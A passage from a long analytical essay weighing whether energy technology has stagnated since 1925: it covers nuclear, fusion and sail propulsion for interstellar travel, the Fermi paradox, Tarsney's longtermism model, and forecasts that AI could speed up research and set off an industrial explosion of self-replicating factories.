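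A nuclear rocket engine is more efficient than a chemical one only because its exhaust is pure hydrogen, which is much lighter than the steam and hydrogen that leave a chemical engine. The reactor runs cooler than a chemical flame, at up to about 2,700 °C according to Aerospace America, because its solid fuel has to stay intact. Realistically, the nuclear engine can be twice as efficient as a chemical one. Aerospace America reports an analysis by two engineers, Meholic and Laube, who think it is unlikely ever to be four or five times as efficient.

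The fragments of a uranium nucleus carry enough energy to leave a perfect rocket at about 4 per cent of the speed of light (12,000 kilometres per second). A reactor used as a heater spreads that energy over a vast amount of hydrogen, which leaves at only 9 kilometres per second. Fissioning one kilogram of uranium releases enough energy to bring about two million kilograms of hydrogen to that speed, so the ship would run out of hydrogen with almost all its uranium unused. As in a nuclear power station, the fuel holds millions of times more energy per kilogram than a chemical fuel, but the temperature that solid materials can withstand limits how much of that advantage can be used.

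The table shows the mass ratio that each kind of exhaust requires. Travelling around the solar system typically takes a total change in speed of roughly 20 kilometres per second. A ship moving at a hundredth of the speed of light would take 425 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, 4.25 light years away.

| Exhaust | Exhaust speed | Mass ratio for 20 km/s | For 1% of light speed | For 10% of light speed |
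|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen burned with oxygen | 4.4 km/s | 93 | 10²⁹⁵ | impossible |
| Hydrogen heated by a reactor | 8.8 km/s | 10 | 10¹⁴⁷ | impossible |
| Fission products, near-ideal | 4% of light speed | 1.002 | 1.3 | 12 |
| Fusion products, near-ideal | 8.4% of light speed | 1.001 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The ships in the second and third rows get their energy from the same reactions in the same uranium. A ship that heats hydrogen could never reach 1 per cent of the speed of light, because it would need 10¹⁴⁷ kilograms of hydrogen for each kilogram of ship, which is more than the mass of the visible universe. A ship that expelled the fission products would need only 300 grams of fuel for each kilogram of ship to reach that speed.

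Within the solar system, a reactor that only heats propellant is very useful. A mass ratio of 10 is about what an ordinary launcher has, while 93 is close to hopeless without several stages. In a Centauri Dreams essay comparing steam with spaceflight, Nick Nielsen calls nuclear rocketry the missing key technology of a spacefaring civilisation. He blames fear of nuclear weapons for the tight control of fissile material, which kept engineers from tinkering with reactors as they had with steam engines. The rocket equation supports his claim about nuclear rocketry for travel within the solar system but not to other stars.

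American engineers built nuclear thermal rocket engines and ran them on the ground in the Rover and NERVA programmes of the 1950s to 1970s, but none flew. According to the National Academies' *Space Nuclear Propulsion for Human Mars Exploration* (2021), the tests showed that a reactor could heat hydrogen enough to produce the exhaust speeds that theory predicted. Vibration from the flowing gas damaged some early reactors, and the engineers had to redesign them.

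A reactor can do better by powering an ion engine, which expels charged atoms at tens of kilometres per second, or perhaps a hundred. With exhaust at 100 kilometres per second and a mass ratio of 20, a ship reaches 300 kilometres per second, a thousandth of the speed of light, and passes Proxima in about 4,250 years. But such a ship needs a heat engine to generate the electricity, and in space it can lose waste heat only by radiation, from large panels that add to its mass. Hotter panels can be smaller, but they raise T_cold in Carnot's formula and so lower the engine's efficiency.

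Engineers would have to avoid the solid core to use the fission products themselves. One proposal is to make the fuel so thin that the fission products escape from it, and steer them out with magnets. Project Orion, an American study that began in 1958, proposed exploding nuclear bombs behind a heavy plate, which would touch the hot gas too briefly to melt. Nobody has built either kind of engine, and there is still no good way to turn fission energy, available since the 1940s, into thrust.

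### Daedalus, Starshot and slow probes

The best-known design for a fusion ship is Project Daedalus, a study by members of the British Interplanetary Society in the 1970s. The ship would have detonated small pellets of deuterium and helium-3 many times a second and let the hot gas push against a magnetic field. About 50,000 of its 54,000 tonnes were fuel. It would have reached 12 per cent of the speed of light and passed Barnard's Star, six light years away, after about fifty years. It could not stop there. Carrying enough fuel to stop its payload of about 450 tonnes would have raised its launch mass to several million tonnes. The designers also had to assume that someone would mine the helium-3 from Jupiter's atmosphere.

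Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016, avoids the rocket equation by keeping the energy source on Earth. Starlust's *Can solar sails send humans to another star?* describes a version in which a mothership carries thousands of very light craft into orbit, and lasers on the Earth push them to at least 20 per cent of the speed of light within minutes. A 100-gigawatt beam reflecting off a sail pushes with a force of about 670 newtons, the weight of an adult, which would bring a four-gram craft to this speed in roughly six minutes. The beam would use about 20 gigawatt-hours of electricity if the lasers were 50 per cent efficient, less than a tenth of the capacity of the grid batteries that the world installed in 2025.

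Starshot has stalled. Its executive director, Pete Worden, said in an email quoted in Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* that the programme is on hold and its staff are trying to pass parts of it to others. The physicist Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, disputes that the project failed. He argues that the first phase was meant only to look for obstacles that would make the idea impossible and to find credible solutions, and that it did so before the pause in 2024. The two accounts agree that nobody is now building the system. According to Starlust, a 2026 review in *Acta Astronautica* found that sail technology must improve by orders of magnitude in several areas.

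Even a working Starshot would send only tiny craft that fly past their target in hours. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) cites worked examples by the engineer Kevin Parkin in which people travel to the stars in later centuries on sails more than 100 metres across. So light pressure could in principle carry settlers too, though they would also need a way to slow down at a star where nobody has built a laser.

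Existing probes are thousands of times slower. Corbet gives the speed of New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015, as 0.000028 of the speed of light. At that speed it would need about 150,000 years to reach Proxima and 3.6 billion years to cross the Galaxy. Voyager 1, at 0.000057 of the speed of light, would need about 75,000 years and 1.75 billion years. The Galaxy is roughly ten billion years old, so a probe at Voyager's speed could have crossed it several times.

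Waiting would also shorten some journeys, because stars move. In about 1.3 million years, a star called Gliese 710 should pass about a sixth of a light year from the Sun. A craft at Voyager's speed could cover that distance in some 3,000 years. Nobody knows whether a machine or a community of people could keep working for that long, and an energy source alone would not ensure it. No engineer has tested anything for even a tenth of that time.

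### Eternity in six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) make the most ambitious version of the optimists' case in *Eternity in six hours*. They argue that humanity could start to settle every galaxy it can ever reach, using a tiny share of the Sun's output. They assume that people can eventually copy anything nature does, such as reproduction, and can automate any task.

1. Automated machines start on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. They mine the planet, make mirrors from its metal and launch them into orbit around the Sun.
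2. The mirrors concentrate sunlight, and the power comes back to Mercury as a beam, which speeds up the mining. After 31 years nothing is left of the planet, and a swarm of mirrors surrounds the Sun.
3. Electromagnetic launchers powered by the swarm fire probes at other galaxies. The probes carry fuel only for stopping.
4. On arrival, each probe puts down a machine of 30 grams that can copy itself. The copies build a new swarm there and send probes to the other stars of that galaxy.

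The estimate is as short as 31 years because of compound growth. A square kilometre of mirror orbiting at Mercury's distance from the Sun needs about 4,000 tonnes of metal. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, each square kilometre in use supplies enough energy over five years to put about 700 more into orbit. Six such rounds are enough to surround the Sun. If each round took fifty years instead of five, the project would take two or three centuries. But the calculation assumes that energy is the only bottleneck and that the factories multiply as fast as the mirrors.

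With fusion rockets for stopping, the probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and launching 1.5 billion of them takes six hours of the swarm's output. With fission rockets, they reach 116 million galaxies at 50 per cent of the speed of light, and the launch takes half an hour of output. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes, as in a conservative 1980 design, the launch would take 11,400 years of output with fusion rockets and 938 years with fission rockets.

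Armstrong and Sandberg say their fission rocket may be the weakest part of the plan, because they assume 90 per cent of the uranium splits. The exhaust speed depends on that share, and the mass ratio depends exponentially on the exhaust speed. If only half the uranium split, a fission probe would weigh about 3,500 tonnes instead of 35. The launch would still take only two days of the Sun's output, so the conclusion would hold. It would fail if the reactor merely heated hydrogen, because the plan needs an engine that expels the fission products at nearly their full speed. Nobody knows how to build such an engine that weighs only a few tonnes.

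Their swarm would use mirrors, solar cells and what they describe as probably "some sort of heat engine" at the focus. Engineers in 1925 already had mirrors and heat engines. If the plan is physically possible, a civilisation could reach Type II without any new source of energy, and Parsons would recognise its main method of energy conversion. The plan also needs machinery that can build more of itself without people, which does not yet exist. Developing it depends on manufacturing and automation, and the record of steam temperatures and turbine efficiency has little bearing on that.

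### Corbet's plateau

If spreading is so easy, the absence of any sign of other civilisations needs explaining. Armstrong and Sandberg's argument makes this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, harder to solve, because civilisations that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from more than two and a half million galaxies.

Corbet explains the lack of evidence for alien civilisations with a principle he calls radical mundanity, that the most mundane explanation physics allows is the most likely. He assumes that technology has a limit, particularly in energy use, and that a modest number of civilisations have roughly reached it.

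Corbet's evidence for a limit is weak. He cites a finding that papers and patents are becoming less disruptive, but it is disputed and would not imply an end to progress even if it were right. He also cites Moore's law and slower growth in the speed of the world's 500 fastest computers, but those concern only computing. American energy use per head has fallen since 1979, as he says, but largely because of prices and efficiency. He grants that the slowdown may be temporary and that a fundamental limit would be reached eventually anyway.

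Corbet may well be right that physics holds no more surprises as useful as electromagnetism. He points out that nobody can see a use for dark matter even if physicists identify it. But it does not follow that civilisations stay far below Type II, because a swarm of mirrors around a star needs no new physics. To explain why nobody builds one, he suggests that civilisations may not want so much power. That is plausible for a civilisation with a stable population, but it is not a technological limit.

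Corbet starts from the idea that humanity is nothing special, and assumes that the Galaxy contains many more than one civilisation and many fewer than ten billion. He picks the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 100,000, and calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites work by Sandberg and colleagues in which estimates of how often civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. Most of that range lies well outside Corbet's. If civilisations are extremely rare, the sky would be just as silent without any plateau in technology.

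Corbet thinks the weakest part of his argument is the claim that boredom and fear keep all of these civilisations from sending out self-copying probes. Boredom is possible on his numbers, because 100,000 civilisations spread evenly over the Galaxy's disc would be about 280 light years from their neighbours, and the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a planet like ours 650 light years away.

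But every one of them has to stay at home. If each civilisation has a one in 10,000 chance of ever sending such probes, the chance that none of the 100,000 does is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005 per cent. With ten civilisations it would be 99.9 per cent. Corbet's explanation therefore requires many civilisations for exploration to become boring, but few for it to be believable that they all stay at home. A shared physical barrier would solve the problem by stopping them all, whatever they wanted. Corbet does not identify one, and he accepts that the nearest stars are probably within reach of present technology.

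The hypothesis is testable, since finding a powerful beacon or a swarm around another star would refute it. Corbet expects that we may detect an ordinary civilisation fairly soon by historical standards. *Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* recounts a search of infrared data from NASA's WISE satellite that found no waste heat from galaxy-wide civilisations. This result is consistent with Corbet's view, but equally with the views that life is rare, that civilisations destroy themselves, or that they choose not to grow. The lack of detections is some evidence that few civilisations spread, but it does not show that energy technology stops them.

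### Settlement speed in Tarsney's model

How much the achievable speed matters to a long-run forecast depends on what the forecast is for. The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses such a forecast to test longtermism, the view that the right thing to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He estimates that spending $1 million on public health in poor countries would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. He compares this with spending the money on reducing the risk of human extinction, which he assumes would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion.

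The value of that tiny change depends on how much future it protects. In Tarsney's model, people begin to settle other stars a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at a constant speed s. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of s × t, so doubling the speed gives eight times as many stars at any date. He also assumes a constant yearly rate r of events that would cancel the benefit, such as a later extinction, or another civilisation taking our place if we had died out. The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt). However small r is, this chance eventually shrinks faster than the number of settled stars grows.

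Tarsney assumes that people settle space at a tenth of the speed of light and that 300 million live at each star. Preventing extinction is then the better use of the money if events that would cancel its effect happen less often than about once every 7,400 years (an annual rate, r, below 0.000135). If people never leave the solar system, such events must happen less often than once every 83 million years (r below 0.000000012). He thinks the first condition is plausible and the second extremely demanding.

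Over the relevant range, the threshold in his model is proportional to s^(3/4). Keeping his other assumptions, that gives:

| Settlement speed (share of light speed) | Highest r at which extinction work is better | One cancelling event every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.00064 | 1,600 years |
| 0.1 (Tarsney's assumption) | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |
| 0.01 | 0.000024 | 42,000 years |
| 0.001 (a fast ion ship) | 0.0000043 | 230,000 years |
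| 0.000057 (Voyager 1) | 0.0000005 | 2 million years |
| No settlement | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |

Tarsney notes that at Voyager's speed his model is almost the same as one without settlement, unless r is very small. After 100,000 years, settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have reached about 90 million stars, by his estimate of stellar density, while settlers at Voyager's speed would have reached only the Alpha Centauri system.

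So the forecast depends heavily on whether ships use a reactor that heats hydrogen or an engine that uses fission or fusion products directly. Anyone pessimistic about engines has reason to move several rows down the table. But the power settlers use at each star matters even more. If they surrounded each star with collectors and used the energy to run simulated minds, then by Tarsney's figures each star would be about three thousand trillion times as valuable as one with 300 million people. Travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light instead of 1 per cent would let them reach only about half a million times as many stars.

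Tarsney's result also changes when he allows for uncertainty instead of using a single value for each quantity. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will ever settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is as low as one in a million. The extinction work is still about 47 times as valuable on average. With everything else unchanged, a stagnationist would have to lower the chance of settlement to about 1 in 47,000 to reverse that result, and a century of slow change in engines is far too weak as evidence to justify doing so.

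The average is this high only because very unlikely outcomes have enormous value. Tarsney is uneasy about decisions that depend on such small probabilities, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. The case for stagnation matters more to someone who ignores outcomes below a certain probability, since it could push the probability of settlement below that threshold.

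## Whether AI could speed up change in energy and materials

In Tarsney's model, space settlement begins a thousand years from now. The main reason people now give for expecting technology to speed up is that AI could take over most research, and if it did, that date could be much too late.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the best-developed case. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had worried that research would dwindle as populations shrank. He and Moorhouse now argue that AI could replace human researchers, and that a century of technological progress would then probably take less than ten years. The forecast assumes that companies keep scaling up AI and that nobody agrees to slow down.

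The fast decade starts soon after AI can do almost all the mental work of research as well as people can, not in 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades and could reach it well within one, and they allow a few more years for the extra research to produce results. If AI matched human researchers in 2045 and the lag was three years, the fast decade would run from 2048 to 2058. A quiet decade after 2025 would not refute their forecast.

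"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a century of progress in a decade by compressing the developments of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, physicists discover fission in mid-1926, the first atomic bomb explodes early in 1927, and astronauts land on the Moon in 1929. The paper's list of the century's physical technologies includes jet aircraft, nuclear power, solar power, fracking, offshore drilling, national electricity grids, synthetic fertilisers and tractors. A stagnationist could accept the whole list and still argue that the material basis of civilisation has changed little, because only nuclear power is a new source of energy and only solar cells convert energy on a new principle. Fracking and offshore drilling extract more of the same fossil fuels, and factories were already making fertiliser and tractors in 1925.

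MacAskill and Moorhouse count scientific and other intellectual advances as technological progress, as well as machines, so their argument doesn't depend on that list. Their calculation treats a century of progress as 100 years of total factor productivity growth at 1.25 per cent a year, which multiplies productivity by about 3.5. At 0.6 per cent, Gordon's figure for 1970 to 1994, a century would multiply it by only 1.8, so the amount of progress in the fast decade depends on which past period's growth rate is used.

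If AI compressed another century like the last into ten years, the effect on the material basis of civilisation would depend on how much the last century changed it. Energy use would grow tenfold, or 26 per cent a year, to about 190 trillion watts. Some changes can't be repeated at any speed, because the technology is too close to its physical limits. Steam turbines became about four times as efficient during the twentieth century, and another fourfold gain would take their efficiency past 100 per cent. Extra research would help most with machines that are far below their limits, such as breeder reactors and engines that expel fission products.

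### How much more research it would take

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for two obstacles. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, as Bloom and his colleagues found, and researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Their formula is

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. When growth is steady, technology grows at 0.75/2.4 of the rate at which research effort grows. Research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, which gives the 1.25 per cent.

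For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort must grow by 40 per cent a year. It must also jump 21.5-fold at the start, because the rate of improvement rises with effort to the power of 0.75 (10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5). After ten years, effort would be 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620 times its original level.

No plausible number of people could supply that much research effort, but AI might. When they wrote, the computation used to train the best models, adjusted for better algorithms, was growing about tenfold a year, and the computation used to run models was growing 2.5-fold. They multiply the two and treat the result as 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort. In their cautious scenario, once AI matches people, its research effort grows only fivefold a year. That is still about a ten-million-fold increase in a decade, enough for over 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

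The weakest step in this argument is treating ten times the training computation as ten times the researchers, which nobody has shown for original research. But even if growth were a thousand times smaller than in the cautious scenario, research effort would still rise 10,000-fold.

### From a discovery to a power station

Researchers also need laboratories, materials and test plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give mental work 70 per cent of the weight in research, and physical work and equipment 30 per cent. If the physical part did not grow at all, the formula would require about 7,400 times as much mental work, rather than 620 times. They round this up to 10,000, which their cautious scenario easily exceeds.

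That adjustment assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments. In a footnote, they try a different formula, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which researchers gradually run out of tasks they can do at the same time and have to wait for results. Under this formula, ten million times the effort raises growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, about thirteenfold. This result leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that when it is included, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

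Energy and materials research involves a lot of waiting. Engineers rate boiler steel by the stress it can bear for 100,000 hours, more than eleven years, at working temperature. They run shorter tests and extrapolate, but a mistake can burst a pipe. A new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory into use, according to *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (Zhan 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily. The United States began a programme in 2011 to cut that time by more than half, and China set up a similar one. More than a decade later, neither programme has widely met its goal.

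The steps that cannot be sped up limit the total speedup. Suppose a new alloy takes 15 years to bring into use, with 12 spent on designing, calculating and choosing what to try, and 3 on tests and construction that nobody can shorten. If AI did the first part instantly, the alloy would still take 3 years, a fivefold speedup. A tenfold speedup would require the tests and construction to take no more than 18 months.

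MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance so fast that a century's worth of progress would fit into a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still. That supports their headline claim, but turbines, steel and reactors might still improve only at the old pace. Their other reply applies better to machines. With almost unlimited thinking available, laboratories could shorten the wait by running only the most informative experiments, mining old data, replacing some tests with simulations and eventually letting robots do the work.

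Some delays come from law and bureaucracy. Scott Alexander's blog post *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that bureaucracy holds up the average large American solar project by five to ten years, partly because opponents can sue under environmental law. Texas had nevertheless approved more solar power over the previous few years than all the other states combined. Better solar cells do not remove such delays, though governments can.

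### AI's results by late 2026

AI has made its greatest advances where a computer can check the answer. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That equals about a century of continuous work by one agent. A mathematician who had worked on the method disputes the credit. Engineers use the same equations to shape turbine blades, but the solution has not made any turbine more efficient.

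AI also does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic, another leading AI company, estimated in a September 2026 post that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The physicist Damon Binder writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. These changes support the first step of the argument, that AI can multiply research effort, though so far most of that effort has gone into software.

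Computers propose far more new materials than laboratories make. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed 380,000 of them as stable, when people had confirmed fewer than 50,000 stable inorganic materials. Zhan also describes ElementsClaw, an AI agent that had screened 2.4 million structures by July 2026 and listed 68,000 possible superconductors. Yet Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on graphene, told a forum in 2026 that he had seen no major breakthrough from five or six years of this work. The chemist Jürgen Caro pointed out that more than 100,000 metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals useful for trapping gases, already exist. Users need these existing materials to survive moisture and impurities.

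In *Material Discovery Bench*, a test by the start-up Discovered Materials, seven AI models searched for an insulator that conducts heat well enough to cool chips stacked on top of one another. All seven found new materials that were stable according to computer calculations, but of the more than 500 candidates they produced, a grader rated only one recipe plausible enough to try in a laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026). The company sells this kind of research, and it tested models from mid-2026, so newer ones may do better. Winn's *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (2026) describes a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that steers AI models away from unstable and impractical designs, which could save much of the cost of screening.

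Laboratories have made a few materials this way. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. It identified them by X-ray diffraction, in which a mixture of two known crystals can look like a single new one. After checking the patterns by hand, the researchers cut the claim to 36 compounds in a January 2026 correction, according to Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University. Thirty-six in 17 days is still fast, but these were small samples of powder, and a useful material also has to be strong, cheap and durable.

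AI already controls real fusion machines. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a very hot gas, or plasma, that can become unstable within milliseconds. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN, a system that runs several machine-learning controllers together on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Most earlier controllers were one-off demonstrations of a single task, such as suppressing one kind of instability. PACMAN came from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026).

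SPARC, a tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, should be a harder test. According to *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026), the chipmaker Nvidia and Google DeepMind are working on a computer model of SPARC that will learn from each pulse and predict the plasma between runs. Commonwealth is confident that SPARC will produce more fusion energy than it takes to heat the plasma, but *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) acknowledges that only one machine had produced net fusion energy by August 2026. Better control could save experimenters years of trial and error, but they would still have to build the magnets, and a deuterium–tritium plant would still need a heat engine.

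### Bits, atoms and robots

So far this record fits the sceptics' expectations. Corbet doubts that runaway AI progress will happen, and thinks that if it does, it will affect the virtual world far more than the physical one. Supercomputers likewise count for little under Greer's test, on The Scholar's Stage, because they only coordinate production.

Corbet gives no argument for his claim, and Greer's is weaker than it looks. Information tools can change the physical world on a huge scale where a lack of information was holding back that change. Binder argues that this is true of robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s. The missing part was a cheap controller that could see, plan and adapt. An AI that could do every desk job could probably run such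 machines too. Binder says present systems are not close to this.

At present, a country gains little from building factories it can't staff, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work of human staff, factories could make workers as well as machines. An **industrial explosion** is the rapid growth that would follow, as robots and factories built more robots and factories.

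Binder estimates the speed from input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy that reinvests everything could grow. For a single industry the rule is simple. If a share *a* of each year's output goes on materials and repairs, and each unit of yearly output needs *k* units of machinery and buildings, then

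growth rate = (1 − a) / k

With a = 0.5 and k = 0.7, for example, the economy grows by about 70 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about a year. Binder did the full calculation for 402 American industries using 2017 figures and also found a doubling time of about a year.

Others have used different methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine factories that copy themselves in two years, using three-quarters of their capacity to do so. *How fast could robot production scale up*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, takes the speed-ups that followed sudden surges in demand, such as mobilisation in the Second World War, and applies them to today's robot industry. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss growth that eventually reaches a doubling every week.

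| Estimate | What doubles | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Today (Hanson) | World output | About 15 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's example | Automated factories | 2.5 years |
| Binder, everything reinvested | Physical output | About 1 year |
| Binder, with construction delays | Physical output | Well under 2 years |
| Binder, half reinvested | Physical output | 20 months |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | Physical output | Closer to 2 years |
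| Epoch AI, wartime-style demand | Yearly production of four-legged robots | 5–8 months |
| Epoch AI, wartime-style demand | Yearly production of established robot types | 10–16 months |
| Davidson and MacAskill, at the peak | Physical economy | About a week |

The weekly figure is speculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the idea of very short doubling times by pointing out that fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double their total weight in less than a week. That shows it is physically possible for flies fed in a laboratory. Binder's figure has better support, but the tables describe a mature economy, and growth would have to start with very few robots and a shortage of machine tools. He expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in another two.

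Binder's calculation assumes no new technology. His economy grows by building more of the factories, motors and power stations of 2017. This growth would be the greatest change in scale in history, but it would need no new source of energy or new principle for converting it. Someone who thinks technology has stagnated since 1925 could therefore consistently expect an industrial explosion. Binder thinks the assumption of no new technology would fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones. Davidson and MacAskill expect a last phase in which machines assemble products atom by atom, which would be a new way of making materials.

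Robin Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, links the idea to his three growth modes. He notes that each earlier change of mode took less time than the economy took to double in the mode before it. If that pattern held, a change now would take less than about 15 years.

Raw materials would run short at different times. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and the climate to limit coal and gas use well before supplies run out. Solar panels supplying a hundred times present energy use would cover about 13 per cent of the oceans, because the sea surface receives about 180 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and good panels convert about 22 per cent of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts is too optimistic. On their own figures, the project needs 20 billion tonnes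 of copper, three times all the known and suspected deposits. Most of it would have to come from much poorer rock, or builders would have to use aluminium instead.

### What data centres show about speed

Data centres, the buildings of computers that run AI and other online services, are a test of how fast industry can build when money is plentiful. They used 788 TWh of electricity in 2025, 40 per cent of it in the United States, according to the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). Evans and Nam calculate that this was 130 TWh more than in 2024, and that data centres accounted for about 2 per cent of the world's electricity use and 15 per cent of the growth in that use.

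Other estimates are about 300 TWh lower, a gap roughly equal to Britain's annual electricity demand. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, and the research firm BloombergNEF gives about 500, according to City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050*. The estimates probably differ because they count different kinds of facility. On any of these figures, data centres use at most about half a per cent of the world's primary energy, and AI accounts for only part of that.

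The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. Capacity in the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, a rate that doubles it in less than a year. So one small part of the physical economy, built by humans, is already growing at about Binder's speed.

The growth has also run into slow supply chains. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists years-long waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. Turbine orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, and the agency expects a shortage of memory chips to last at least until the end of 2027. For these reasons the agency has kept its 2030 forecast near its earlier level, at 950 TWh. Binder's model also has electricity generation growing fairly slowly, because the sector is already a large part of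 the economy and needs a lot of capital to expand.

The agency also estimates that AI-driven economic growth could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent by 2035, and that known uses of AI could save about 13 exajoules, or 3 per cent of the energy that reaches final users. Both are small compared with the tenfold growth of the last century. They are reasonable estimates for software that makes offices and factories somewhat more efficient, but they don't cover AI that could replace researchers or builders.

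### Dates and reach

If Greer and Corbet are right, energy technology will keep improving by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year, and AI gives no reason to bring forward any forecast about space. If research speeds up but experiments and construction hold energy technology back, the forecast dates should come earlier, but by less than the speed-up in research alone would imply. The millionfold improvement would take about 700 years at 2 per cent a year, about 240 at 6 per cent and about 75 at 20 per cent.

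An industrial explosion would change energy and materials the most. If energy use doubled every year, civilisation would reach Type I on the Kardashev scale in about nine years and Type II in about 42, compared with 315 and 1,480 years at 2 per cent growth. Waste heat would limit growth on Earth, so after little more than a decade the new industry would have to stop growing or move into space.

The effect on reach is smaller, because faster research does not raise any upper limit, and reaching a limit a few centuries earlier matters little to a civilisation with hundreds of millions of years ahead of it. But AI researchers would remove one possible cause of permanent stagnation, the shrinking supply of human researchers that Jones models.

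Faster research would also make it clearer whether a ceiling exists. In the worked example with three equally likely hypotheses, ten centuries without a fundamental change raised the probability of a ceiling from 33 to 73 per cent. If AI did ten centuries of energy research in one and found nothing new, people would have comparable evidence by about 2150 instead of the year 3000, and a discovery would settle the question sooner.

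Faster change could also reduce reach by making disaster more likely. If protective and dangerous technologies both arrived ten times as fast, the chance of protection coming before disaster would stay the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that protection would lag, because laws, treaties and human judgement do not speed up with research. They compare a century of progress in a decade to living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In the earlier example, with Ord's estimate of the risk and one protective change a century, protection came first 85 per cent of the time. If the dangers arrived ten times as fast and protection only five times as fast, that would fall to 73 per cent.
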